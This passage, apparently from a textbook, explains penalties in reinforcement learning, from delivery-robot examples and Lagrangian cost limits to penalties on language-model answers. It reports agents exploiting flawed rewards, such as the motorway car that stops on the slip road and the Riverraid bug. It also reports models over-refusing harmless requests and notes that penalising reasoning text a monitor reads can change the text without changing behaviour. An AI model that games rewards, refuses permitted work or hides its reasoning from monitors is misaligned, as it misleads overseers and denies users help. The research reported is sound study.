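Suppose the delivery robot earns 20 points for a delivery, loses 1 per step and loses w for each bump. It has a short route of 10 steps, with 0.5 bumps on average, and a long route of 16 steps, with 0.1 bumps. It can also decline the job, for a return of 0. The expected returns are

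short route: 10 − 0.5w

long route: 4 − 0.1w

declining: 0

| Penalty per bump, w | Short route | Long route | Declining | Best choice | Bumps per job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.5 | 3.5 | 0 | Short route | 0.5 |
| 14 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 0 | Short route | 0.5 |
| 16 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 0 | Long route | 0.1 |
| 39 | −9.5 | 0.1 | 0 | Long route | 0.1 |
| 41 | −10.5 | −0.1 | 0 | Declining | 0 |

The robot takes the short route when the penalty weight w is below 15, takes the long route when w is from 15 to 40, and declines the delivery when w is above 40. Raising w from 5 to 14 therefore does not change the number of bumps. Raising it from 14 to 16 cuts bumps by 80 per cent, and raising it from 39 to 41 stops all deliveries.

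With more options the jumps would be smaller, but no weight would make the robot choose some compromises. For example, a third route with 13 steps and 0.35 bumps would return 7 − 0.35w. That beats the short route only if w is above 20, and the long route only if w is below 12, so the robot would never take it.

The right weight also depends on the rest of the task. If the recipient moves 3 steps further away, the short route returns 7 − 0.5w and the long route returns 1 − 0.1w. The robot then takes the short route up to a weight of 14 and declines the task above that, and the long route is never best. At a weight of 20, the robot therefore takes the long route to the near office but declines to go to the far one.

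Penalty weights transfer just as badly between simulated tasks. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares eight fixed weights from 0.3 to 1,000 in five environments. The largest weight that kept the average return above 75 per cent of its unpenalised level was 1 in one environment, 10 in two and 30 in the other two.

### A penalty that changed how game agents played

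Ubisoft's *Roller Champions* is a video game in which two teams of three skate round an oval arena. A team has to carry the ball through a series of checkpoints before it can score, and it can skate extra laps to make the goal worth more. It loses those laps if the other team takes the ball. In *Reinforcement Learning Agents for Ubisoft's Roller Champions* (2020), Iskander, Alonso and colleagues trained agents to fill in for players who disconnect and to serve as practice opponents.

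Each team received rewards for passing checkpoints and a reward of 2 for each point scored. Whenever one team earned a reward, the other received a penalty equal to that reward times a *penalty multiplier*. With a multiplier of 1, the agents played cautiously and never attempted goals worth several points. With a multiplier of one half, they often attempted these goals and also defended well. With no penalty, they very quickly learned to score these goals but took longer to learn to defend.

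A simplified choice shows why the multiplier matters so much. Suppose a team can score one point now, for a reward of 2, or skate another lap and try for a three-point goal, worth 6. The attempt succeeds 45 per cent of the time, and otherwise the opponents score one point. With a multiplier of m, the extra lap is worth

0.45 × 6 − 0.55 × 2m = 2.7 − 1.1m

Taking the extra lap gives a return of 2.7 with no penalty, 2.15 at half penalty and 1.6 at full penalty. The best choice switches from the extra lap to the immediate goal at a penalty multiplier of about 0.64.

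Iskander and colleagues used the multiplier to produce agents of different difficulty, so its strong effect was useful to them. But in an early version of the system, agents trained with penalties ended up doing nothing. The researchers fixed this by blocking actions that were impossible at that moment, such as throwing a ball the player didn't have. They do not report how many training runs they made at each setting.

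### A limit on expected cost

Most designers would find it easier to choose an acceptable number of bumps than to decide how many points to deduct for each bump. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the fine is fixed and the pay is high enough, reckless driving can be the best policy. The designer could instead choose an acceptable collision rate and let the training program adjust the fine until the car meets it.

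The formal version is a *constrained Markov decision process*. At each step the agent receives a reward and, separately, a cost. With J(π) for the expected return of policy π and J_C(π) for its expected total cost, the problem is to

maximise J(π), subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

where d is the limit. The usual way to solve it brings back a penalty, with a weight that changes during training. The agent maximises J(π) − λJ_C(π), and after each round the program updates λ, the *Lagrange multiplier*:

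λ ← max(0, λ + K(J_C − d))

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls λ a learned price of violating the constraint. λ rises while the cost is above the limit and falls while the cost is below it, and K sets how fast λ changes.

If the designer of the delivery robot allows an average of 0.2 bumps per trip, the best policy is to take the short route on one trip in four, chosen at random. This uses the whole allowance, because the robot gains nothing by staying below the limit. The average return before any bump penalty is 5.5, compared with 4 for always taking the long route.

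The update rule does not easily reach this mixture. Suppose K is 20 and the robot relearns its best route completely after every update. While it takes the short route, λ rises by 20 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 6 per round, from 0 to 6, 12 and 18. At 18 the long route is better, so λ falls by 2 per round, to 16 and then 14. At 14 the short route is better again, and λ jumps to 20. It then cycles through 20, 18, 16 and 14 until training stops. Averaged over a cycle, the robot meets the limit exactly. But the finished robot takes only one route, and if training stops after it has relearned at λ = 14, it takes the short route, which has 0.5 bumps.

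Real policies also take time to respond to a change in λ, which causes another kind of swing. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, point out that λ is in effect a running total of past violations. It keeps growing until the cost is back at the limit, so it is highest just when the extra penalty is no longer needed. The cost then falls below the limit, λ slowly shrinks, and the cost rises past the limit again.

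Their remedy comes from control engineering:

λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂)

Here Δ is the current excess over the limit, I is the running total of past excesses, and ∂ is the latest increase in cost, or zero if the cost fell. The Δ term becomes zero as soon as the cost returns to the limit. The ∂ term raises the penalty while the cost is rising, even if the cost is still below the limit.

In tests with simulated robots, adding the first term to the running total removed most of the swings and kept returns high over a wide range of settings. Speeding up the running total without the first term also removed the swings, but returns fell because λ jumped between extremes.

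### What the benchmarks found

OpenAI released Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks for measuring progress on this problem. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Ray, Achiam and Amodei tested five methods on 18 of the tasks. A simple point robot, a car or a four-legged robot called Doggo had to reach goals, press buttons or push a box while avoiding hazards. Each episode had 1,000 steps. Every step in which the robot did something unsafe added 1 to a total, which was limited to 25 per episode.

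The researchers ran PPO and TRPO, two standard policy-gradient algorithms, with and without a multiplier. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) is instead designed to keep every update within the limit. In the table, a value of 1 equals the result of PPO without a limit.

| Method | Return, all 18 tasks | Cost above the limit, all 18 tasks | Return, Doggo only |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no limit | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
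| PPO with multiplier | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| TRPO, no limit | 1.09 | 1.13 | 0.69 |
| TRPO with multiplier | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.55 |

The multipliers removed at least 97 per cent of the excess cost, but also 70 to 76 per cent of the return. Doggo achieved almost nothing with a limit, although it learned to walk and reach its goals without one. Ray and colleagues used three training runs per task and tuned the settings by hand, so better tuning might have improved these results.

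Some loss of return is unavoidable, since part of the return came from driving through hazards. Judging a method therefore requires knowing the best return possible within the limit. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, estimated this best return for eight tasks from a later version of the benchmark. They trained agents ten times at each of 25 fixed weights from 0.1 to 10 and plotted the average return against the average cost. Including their other tests, they carried out 2,480 training runs.

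The slope of such a curve is the return an agent gains for each extra unit of the penalised quantity. For the delivery robot, taking the short route instead of the long one gains 6 points for 0.4 more bumps, a slope of 15. Taking the long route instead of declining gains 4 points for 0.1 more bumps, a slope of 40. The robot's behaviour changes abruptly at penalty weights equal to these two slopes.

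Spoor and colleagues found that the slopes differed greatly between tasks, and between limits within a task. When a point robot drove in circles, tightening the limit from 25 to 10 reduced the best return within the limit only from 46.1 to 43.4. When it travelled between goals, the standard update scored 22.8 with a limit of 25 and 6.6 with a limit of 10, though it slightly exceeded the limit of 25.

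Spoor and colleagues also compared three ways of setting the multiplier, at two limits for each of the eight tasks. The standard update gave the best return within the limit in seven of the 16 cases, a version of Stooke and colleagues' method in six, and a fixed weight chosen from the curves in two. In the remaining case, all three exceeded the limit. They tried only one setting of Stooke and colleagues' method, without the term that responds to rising costs, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well that method can work.

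A fixed penalty weight was unreliable even when chosen from 25 candidates. For a four-legged body with a cost limit of 25, it gave an average return of −2,602 over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 6,697. The standard update averaged 3,387 with a standard deviation of 23, but it slightly exceeded the cost limit.

Researchers were still trying to reduce the swings in 2026. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, estimate how the changing policy disturbs the cost and adjust λ to cancel the effect. They also start with a limit near the agent's present cost and tighten it smoothly, much as designers of walking robots raise penalties gradually. They report 74 per cent fewer violations in the best case. *CSPO* (2026) is designed to return to the limit faster after a violation, and *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network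 for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a neural network to set a separate multiplier for each state.

### Rare disasters inside an average

A limit on the expected penalty treats frequent small harms and rare large ones as equal if their average penalty is the same. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a light bump and 1,000 for an injury. One robot lightly bumps somebody on every trip, while another causes no light bumps but injures one person in every 1,000 trips. Both have an expected penalty of 1 per trip, so a limit of 1 allows both.

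Training may also miss the danger. A batch of 100 trips has about a 90 per cent chance of containing no injury. The measured cost is then zero and λ falls, which makes the dangerous policy more attractive. In the other batches, the measured cost is at least 10 per trip and λ rises sharply.

A designer can instead limit the average cost of the worst outcomes, a measure known as *conditional value at risk*. Over the worst 1 per cent of trips, the first robot's average cost is 1 and the second's is 100. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) compares its method with WCSAC, an earlier method that uses this measure. Conditional value at risk takes a lot of data to estimate, since the worst 1 per cent of 100 trips is a single trip.

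In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) argue that an expected-cost limit above zero suits harms such as wear or battery use, but that no amount of catastrophic failure is acceptable. They therefore set the limit to zero. Since costs can't be negative, an agent that meets this limit never causes the harm.

A cost limit of zero can easily produce an agent that avoids the task. Wagner and colleagues give an example in which an agent can enter a state where one action safely earns a reward and another may cause harm. An untrained agent sometimes picks the harmful action, so the quickest way to reduce the cost is to stop entering the state. They show that CPO never makes entering more likely here, so an agent that enters half the time before training can never earn more than half of the best reward.

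Their own method requires each update to achieve only a fraction of the largest cost reduction available, which leaves room to learn the safe action inside the state. They prove that an idealised version reaches zero cost, and the highest reward possible at that cost, when the numbers of states and actions are finite. The practical version has weaker guarantees, and the paper assumes that training takes place where violations do no damage. The task must also have a useful policy with zero cost. The delivery robot's task has no such policy, because the robot can avoid every bump only by declining the job.

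*ROSARL* (2023) calculates a penalty and uses it in place of the reward whenever the agent is in an unsafe state. It uses no limit. On one of the original Safety Gym tasks, its agent explored more safely than agents with a limit of 25, but struggled to earn rewards while avoiding unsafe states.

None of these methods can correct a cost that measures the wrong thing. Ray and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that constraints only move this problem from the reward to the cost. The delivery robot that reverses into people has a measured cost of zero, so the multiplier falls to zero too.

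### Rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Designers could also help the robot learn by rewarding it for getting closer to the recipient, so that it earns something before its first delivery. But such a reward can change which policy is best, as it did in the boat-racing game. Iskander and colleagues had the same problem when they wanted their agents to skate on the arena's walls. They gave the player with the ball a reward of up to 0.003 for being high on a wall. The agents collected this reward and stopped trying to score. A goal ended the episode, so scoring would also have stopped the reward.

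In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell published a form of extra reward that avoids this, called *potential-based shaping*. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for each step from s to s′. Over an episode of N steps, the discounted sum of these additions is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

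The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and so on, until only the first and last terms are left. If the designer sets the potential of every terminal state to zero, the sum is −Φ(s₀). This depends only on where the episode starts, so it is the same for every policy and doesn't change which one is best.

If the potential is minus the distance to the recipient and γ is 1, the robot gains 1 point for each step closer and loses 1 for each step away, so walking in circles earns nothing overall. With a potential based on height, the skaters would likewise have lost on the way down whatever they gained on the way up.

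Ng and colleagues also proved that any extra reward that depends only on the step taken and doesn't have this form will change the best policy in at least one task. Designers who use another form therefore have to check whether it changes the best policy in their own task.

Shaping does not fix a bad reward. In the staircase example, falling returned −2 and prompt delivery −5, with the recipient 25 steps away. Shaping by distance adds 25 to both, so falling still scores higher, at 23 to 20. Shaping may even help the robot discover the stairs, because the potential rises from about −25 to 0 when the episode ends, which gives the robot about 25 points at the moment it falls.

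For the same reason, shaping can't replace a bump penalty, whose purpose is to change which route is best. The guarantee also covers only the best policy, which training may not find. A potential based on straight-line distance can lead the robot into a dead end next to the recipient's office, where it must first lose reward to get out.

### Whether to correct an unexpected strategy

To decide whether to correct an unexpected strategy, the designer again needs a measure that was not used in training, like the hidden performance function in the grid puzzles. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents on nine flawed rewards and judged them by a "true" reward that the agents never received.

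In one simulation, an agent controlled a car joining a motorway. The true reward depended on the average journey time, but the agent was trained on the average speed of the traffic. Agents with small neural networks merged, which slowed the other cars slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped on the slip road and never merged. The average speed went up, but so did the average journey time, because the passengers in the stopped car were stuck.

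The true reward fell in five of the nine cases as the networks grew, and in four of those it fell suddenly. These drops happened while the reward function used in training stayed the same, so a designer who has tested a reward function on a small model still has to test it on a larger one.

Four of the nine flawed rewards measured the right things but gave one of them too little weight. Only one of these four led to a lower true reward in larger networks, compared with four of the other five, which measured something different or left something out. In these tasks, a wrong weight did harm less often than a wrong or missing measure, though the sample is small and the researchers invented the flaws themselves.

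A flawed reward can still lead to a good strategy. In the Atari game *Riverraid*, Pan and colleagues rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and used the game's score as the true reward. Agents with larger networks shot less but flew better, and scored more by passing checkpoints. Other agents found a bug that kept the plane at the start while the game ran on, so they passed no checkpoints. Both strategies earned a high training reward.

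The designer must also ask whether the new behaviour serves the purpose of the system. The *Roller Champions* agents bounced the ball off a wall when an opponent blocked a pass, which suits a sports game. They also always skated in a group, because players moved faster in another player's wake, and used a dodge move to reverse direction sharply at a checkpoint. The agents' behaviour helped reveal what needed changing in the game, and the developers later weakened the wake effect and changed the dodge to a side-step, rather than changing the reward. More competitive agents were not always more useful. The team sometimes preferred agents trained for 30 to 40 million steps to those trained for 60 million, because the agents with less training were less predictable.

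If the strategy does some harm, the designer has to weigh that harm against the cost of correcting it. For Iskander and colleagues, a new model took one to four days. Other systems take longer, and a further penalty may open a new loophole. Correction is worthwhile if

n × h > C + p × n × h′

where n is the number of future uses, h is the harm per use, C is the cost of retraining and testing, p is the chance that the new penalty leads to another bad strategy, and h′ is the harm per use of that strategy.

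Suppose the delivery robot has started cutting through a kitchen, which delays the staff at a cost of 5p per trip. Retraining costs £400 and has a 20 per cent chance of producing a new strategy that is twice as harmful. Over 20,000 trips, the kitchen route costs £1,000 and retraining has an expected cost of £800, so the designer should retrain the robot. Over 10,000 trips, the figures are £500 and £600, so it is better to leave the robot alone. The two costs are equal at about 13,300 trips.

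The chance of a new loophole is the hardest of these numbers to estimate. It depends on the details of the new penalty, such as whether the robot can enter the kitchen without triggering the sensor at the door. The formula assumes that the designer discovers a new strategy only after the robot has used it for all of its trips. Testing the retrained robot with a separate measure would lower the expected harm, and shutting the kitchen door might make retraining unnecessary. If the strategy could injure someone, the designer should take the robot out of use before calculating the expected harm.

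## Penalising the answers of language models

A language model, a neural network that writes text piece by piece, can answer a question in a practically unlimited number of ways, whereas a delivery robot penalised for cutting through a kitchen has only a few other routes to choose from. Penalising a bad answer does not determine what replaces it, and usually the model gives another answer that was already likely.

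### Where the probability goes

The network gives each possible answer i a score, zᵢ, and the *softmax* function turns the scores into probabilities:

πᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / Σ e^(zⱼ)

The probabilities add up to 1, so whatever one answer loses must go to others. If the policy-gradient update acts directly on the scores, it becomes

zᵢ ← zᵢ + α(G − V)(1[i = y] − πᵢ)

Here y is the answer the model gave, 1[i = y] is 1 for that answer and 0 for the rest, and G − V is again the actual return minus the estimate. If α is 1 and the return is one point below the estimate, the score of y falls by 1 − π_y. The score of each other answer rises by that answer's probability, so the scores of the most likely alternatives rise most.

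The table applies this to a question with four possible answers.

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| After a penalty for the first | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| After a further penalty for the second | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| After a penalty for the fourth only | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.065 | 0.002 |

In the second row, the first answer loses 0.199 of probability, and 0.192 of that goes to the second answer, whether or not the second answer is any good. If the third answer is correct, the model has mostly replaced one wrong answer with another. But it now gives the second answer most often, so the next penalty will probably apply to that answer, raising the third answer's probability to 0.12. Repeated penalties can therefore lead the model to the right answer by elimination, provided that answer had some probability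 to begin with.

In the last row, the penalty on the fourth answer lowers its probability by less than 0.01, because that probability was only about 0.01 to begin with. The third answer loses 0.025, although it was not penalised, and the first gains 0.04. In this step, only an answer with a probability above about 0.42 can gain. Ren and Sutherland (2024) call this the "squeezing effect" in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*. Such steps are rare when a model learns only from its own answers, because it would give the fourth answer once in 100 attempts. They are more common when the training uses a fixed collection of bad answers, many of which the model would hardly ever give.

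### Training on mistakes alone

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, tested how much a model can learn from penalties alone. They trained a model with about 7 billion weights, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on 7,500 mathematics problems. The model attempted each problem eight times, and a program checked the final answers. One version used only the wrong attempts, with a reward of −1, and another used only the correct ones, with a reward of +1. For comparison, they ran PPO and GRPO, which use both correct and wrong attempts. GRPO scores each attempt against the average of a group of attempts at the same problem.

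The table gives the percentage of test problems the model solved in a single attempt and the percentage it solved at least once in 256 attempts.

| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Correct attempts only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong attempts only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
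| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |

Training with penalties alone did nearly as well as PPO when the model had a single attempt at each MATH problem, and the model kept producing varied solutions. Training on correct attempts concentrated the probability on a few solutions, so extra attempts helped less. The AIME results are weaker evidence because that test has only 30 problems, so a gap of 6.6 points is a difference of two problems.

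The untrained model could already solve 96.9 per cent of the MATH problems given enough attempts, so the penalties only had to make wrong answers less likely for probability to move to good ones. Results from a second model, Qwen3-4B, support this explanation. With its extended reasoning switched off, it reached 94.0 per cent on MATH after training with penalties alone, close to the 94.5 per cent it scores with extended reasoning. Rewards alone did not improve it. A model that hardly ever finds a correct answer would presumably gain much less from penalties.

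Zhu and colleagues add that the penalty does little damage to what the model already does well. The update applies to each *token*, a word or part of a word. If a token with a probability of 0.99 occurs in a wrong answer, the penalty lowers its score by only 0.01 per unit step, so the model's grammar stays mostly intact.

This explanation is incomplete. One version of the training raises the total probability of correct answers, and the other lowers the total probability of wrong ones. These totals add up to 1, so the two aims are the same, and the updates would be identical if the program could average over every possible answer. The difference in results must come from the small number of attempts and from other details of the training.

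Performance also fell when training with penalties alone continued for hundreds of steps. Zhu and colleagues avoided this by keeping the rewards for correct attempts at a tenth of their normal size. This gave a score on MATH of 76.6 per cent with one attempt per problem and 96.7 per cent with 256. They worked mainly with Qwen models, which are known to be strong at mathematics.

### When good answers lose probability

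*Direct preference optimisation*, or DPO, trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, and increases the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the rejected one's. This ratio can grow while both probabilities shrink. If the preferred answer falls from 0.2 to 0.1 and the rejected one from 0.1 to 0.01, the ratio rises from 2 to 10 and the loss falls, even though the model has become less likely to give the preferred answer.

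Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call a fall in the preferred answer's probability "likelihood displacement". They produced it by training a small model, OLMo-1B, on a single prompt to prefer "No" to "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to a low of 0.01 during training, averaged over ten runs, and much of the lost probability went to "Yes".

The example with four separate answers can't explain this, because in a real network the answers share features. Suppose the network represents each word by two numbers, one for negation and one for emphasis. "No" is (1, 0), "Never" is (1, 1) and "Yes" is (−1, −0.5). If "No" is the preferred answer and "Never" the rejected one, part of the update moves the network's internal state along "No" minus "Never", which is (0, −1) because their equal negation cancels out. This movement changes the score of "No"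 by 0, "Never" by −1 and "Yes" by +0.5. Another part of the update raises "No" directly, so the outcome depends on which part is larger.

Training a model to refuse more unsafe requests can make it refuse fewer. Razin and colleagues trained two models that already refused most such requests. Each model wrote two answers to every request, and the training favoured refusals over answers that complied. But for over 70 per cent of the requests both answers were refusals, so the training penalised one refusal and favoured another. On the training requests, the refusal rate of Gemma-2B-IT fell from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent, and that of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent. When the researchers trained on only the 5 per cent of pairs whose answers had the least similar internal representations, refusal rates rose.

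*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), Ren's thesis, examines where the lost probability goes during a longer run of DPO. Nearly every answer that Ren tracked became less likely, including preferred answers and unrelated text. The probability moved to a sequence of the most likely tokens at each position, which need not be grammatical. Models trained this way sometimes repeated themselves, and one thanked the user over and over.

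Ren's remedy is to train the model to imitate both the preferred and the rejected answers first, so that the rejected ones are no longer so unlikely when DPO penalises them. After four rounds of DPO, the resulting model's answers beat those of an ordinary DPO model in 69 per cent of comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 60 per cent of those judged by Claude. If the rejected answers are dangerous, however, the remedy trains the model to imitate dangerous answers.

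Reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts reduces the problem but does not remove it. In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) updated small models with GRPO on one mathematics problem at a time. For some problems, the correct solutions barely became more likely, or even became less likely. These were often problems where a wrong attempt was nearly right. In one such problem, the task was to count the odd primes below 30. A wrong attempt listed the primes correctly but missed 29 in a later step and gave 8 instead of 9. The penalty applied to every token in that attempt, including the correct list.

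Yet when Deng and colleagues removed the penalties, the average score on five mathematics tests fell from 41.1 to 39.8. Weakening the penalty only for the tokens that most resembled parts of correct solutions raised the score from 41.1 to 41.9. The differences are small, but they suggest that the penalties were useful overall and too strong for some tokens.

These findings conflict less with those of Zhu and colleagues than they seem to. A mathematics problem has many correct solutions, so a model can become less likely to give one of them and still solve the problem more often. A refusal can also be worded in many ways, but Razin and colleagues counted refusals of any kind, and the total still fell. Penalties seem safest when the rejected answer is clearly different from the good ones and is one the model would have given quite often.

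### Work since 2025

*Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) cautions against concluding too much from a single update, because penalties interact with rewards as the model changes. The four-answer table has the same limitation. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) extends the analysis to models that use search tools. It finds that the wrong attempts that do the most harm to correct ones are those the model was unlikely to make and those that resemble correct attempts.

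Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPS*, report squeezing in GRPO itself. As training went on, the share of problems that a model could solve at least once in 128 attempts did not rise steadily. They therefore alternate GRPO with rounds in which the model imitates a sample of its own earlier attempts, especially unlikely ones. In their most striking result, this raised the share for a model with 1.5 billion weights from 53.3 to 63.3 per cent on one competition test, which is three more problems out of 30.

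Near misses are useful as well as risky. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) trains a separate model to write wrong solutions with plausible reasoning and uses these as negative examples. It cites earlier evidence that models learn more from near misses than from random errors. This is compatible with the harm that Deng and colleagues found. A near miss shows exactly where a solution goes wrong, but a penalty on the whole attempt also falls on the steps before the error.

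*Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) gives a different reason to rely on penalties. Some checkers are reliable only when they reject an answer. For example, a program that fails a test is faulty, but one that passes every test may still have a fault that no test covers. If 98 per cent of rejected answers are wrong but 20 per cent of accepted answers are also wrong, rewarding every accepted answer reinforces many mistakes. The paper treats accepted answers as unconfirmed.

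### When "I don't know" scores better

A penalty for wrong answers can also teach a model not to answer, which is sometimes desirable. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a model for the birthday of one of the researchers, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. They blame this partly on tests that give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so guessing scores better on average than not answering, which always gets 0. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined score answers only as right or wrong.

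They propose giving 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for an error. If the model's answer is correct with probability p, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above 0 only if p is greater than t. With t at 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. (The paper prints 2, which doesn't match its own formula and would set the threshold at two thirds.) An answer with a 90 per cent chance of being right is then worth 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, one with a 75 per cent chance is worth 0, and one with a 60 per cent chance is worth 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6. The random birthday is worth about −2.99.

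Kalai and colleagues want each test to state its confidence threshold in the instructions. Otherwise the instructions don't specify how cautious a model should be, and no single model will be best under every penalty. They propose the rule for tests, but a training program can use the same scores as rewards.

Raising the penalty prevents errors but also reduces the number of correct answers. Suppose a model faces 100 questions and can predict exactly how likely it is to answer each one correctly. It has a 95 per cent chance on 40 of them, 80 per cent on 30, 60 per cent on 20 and 20 per cent on 10.

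| Penalty for an error | Threshold | Questions answered | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 76 | 24 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 90 | 74 | 16 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 70 | 62 | 8 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 40 | 38 | 2 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Raising the penalty from 0 to 1 prevents eight errors and loses two correct answers. Raising it from 3 to 9 prevents six errors and loses 24 correct answers. Whether this is worth it depends on how much harm an error does. At a penalty of 99, no answer improves the model's expected score.

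If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 3, a model that is right 60 per cent of the time averages −0.6 per question by answering everything. If it can't yet tell which of its answers are right, it does better by always declining, just as an unskilled robot does better by standing still. It then gets no further evidence about which answers would have been right.

Faulty marking also makes declining more attractive. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a program that compares answers with a reference list can reject a correct answer because the list lacks that wording. If this happens to one correct answer in ten, then at a penalty of 3 the chance that an answer is correct must exceed 0.75/0.9, or about 83 per cent, for answering to score better on average than declining. At a penalty of 9, even an answer that is certain to be correct has the same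 expected score as declining.

Measurements of one model suggest that models roughly follow such thresholds. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Gemma 27B was allowed to decline to answer. When the instructions stated no threshold, it tended to decline if its confidence was below about 39 per cent. When they stated one, it was moderately too cautious. If the threshold rose by 10 points, the model's confidence had to rise by about 15 points for it to remain equally likely to answer. The experiment varied the instructions, not the penalties used in training.

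### Refusing harmless requests

Developers also train models to decline dangerous requests, which can lead the models to decline harmless ones that sound similar (*over-refusal*). Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, measured over-refusal while varying the amount of safety data in the training. The model refused between 15 and 27 per cent of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, and the rate tended to rise with the amount of safety data. For example, it refused to give a recipe for "Christmas crack", a sweet. It wrongly refused at most 0.05 per cent of ordinary requests, so a test without borderline cases would have missed the problem.

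More safety data pushes a model harder towards refusing, much as a heavier penalty does. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which proposes a method for reducing over-refusal, uses Ren and Sutherland's analysis to trace how training on one prompt affects the model's response to another. The effect depends on how similarly the network processes the two prompts. A question about killing a person and one about killing a computer process share several words, so a penalty for answering the first can also make the model less willing to answer the second.

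Suppose the model refuses the harmless computer question 5 per cent of the time, and half of any change in the refusal score on the dangerous question carries over to the harmless one. If penalties raise the score on the dangerous question by 2, the score on the harmless question rises by 1, and the model refuses the harmless question about 13 per cent of the time. If penalties raise the score on the dangerous question by 4, the model refuses the harmless one 28 per cent of the time. The designer can counteract this by rewarding helpful answers to harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones, so that the model also learns when not to refuse.

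### Penalties for long answers

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, sometimes using thousands of tokens for one problem. This takes computing time, so developers often penalise length. For example, a model might earn 1 point for a correct answer and lose c points per 1,000 tokens.

| | Short reasoning | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Easy problem | 500 tokens, 95% correct | 4,000 tokens, 97% correct |
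| Hard problem | 500 tokens, 20% correct | 8,000 tokens, 70% correct |

Long reasoning is worthwhile for the model on the easy problem if c is below 0.02/3.5, or about 0.006, and on the hard problem if c is below 0.5/7.5, or about 0.067. Between those values the model behaves as the developer wants, reasoning briefly where more would add little and at length where it matters. Just above 0.067, accuracy on the hard problem drops from 70 to 20 per cent, which would hardly show in an average over mostly easy problems.

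*When More Is Less* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that accuracy rises and then falls as reasoning gets longer, and that harder problems need longer reasoning. As with the delivery robot's bump penalty, a length penalty weighted for one set of problems can therefore be too heavy for another.

One way round this is to compare the lengths of attempts at the same problem. The developers of Kimi k1.5, a model released in 2025, gave the shortest attempt a bonus of 0.5 and the longest a penalty of 0.5, and scored the others in between. A wrong attempt could incur the penalty but never earn the bonus, so the model gained nothing from short wrong answers. The penalty still slowed the early stages of training, so the developers trained without it first and added it later. Designers of walking robots introduce their penalties late for the same reason.

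Shorter reasoning need not be much less accurate. In *ThinkPrune*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion weights under a token limit that they tightened in stages. On the 2024 AIME problems, its reasoning became half as long and its accuracy fell by 2 percentage points. Much of the original reasoning was therefore unnecessary for that model on that test, but a developer would still have to check other kinds of problems.

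A penalty for wrong answers can also unintentionally make answers longer. The original form of GRPO divides each attempt's total by its number of tokens, so a penalty of 1 comes to 0.001 per token in a wrong attempt of 1,000 tokens, but only 0.00025 per token in one of 4,000. Training therefore discourages long mistakes less than short ones. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) identified this bias in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. When they removed it along with a related bias, wrong answers became much shorter.

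Developers can also penalise the content of the reasoning text that a monitor reads, but this can change the text without changing the model's behaviour.

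## Pain as a training signal in animals and people

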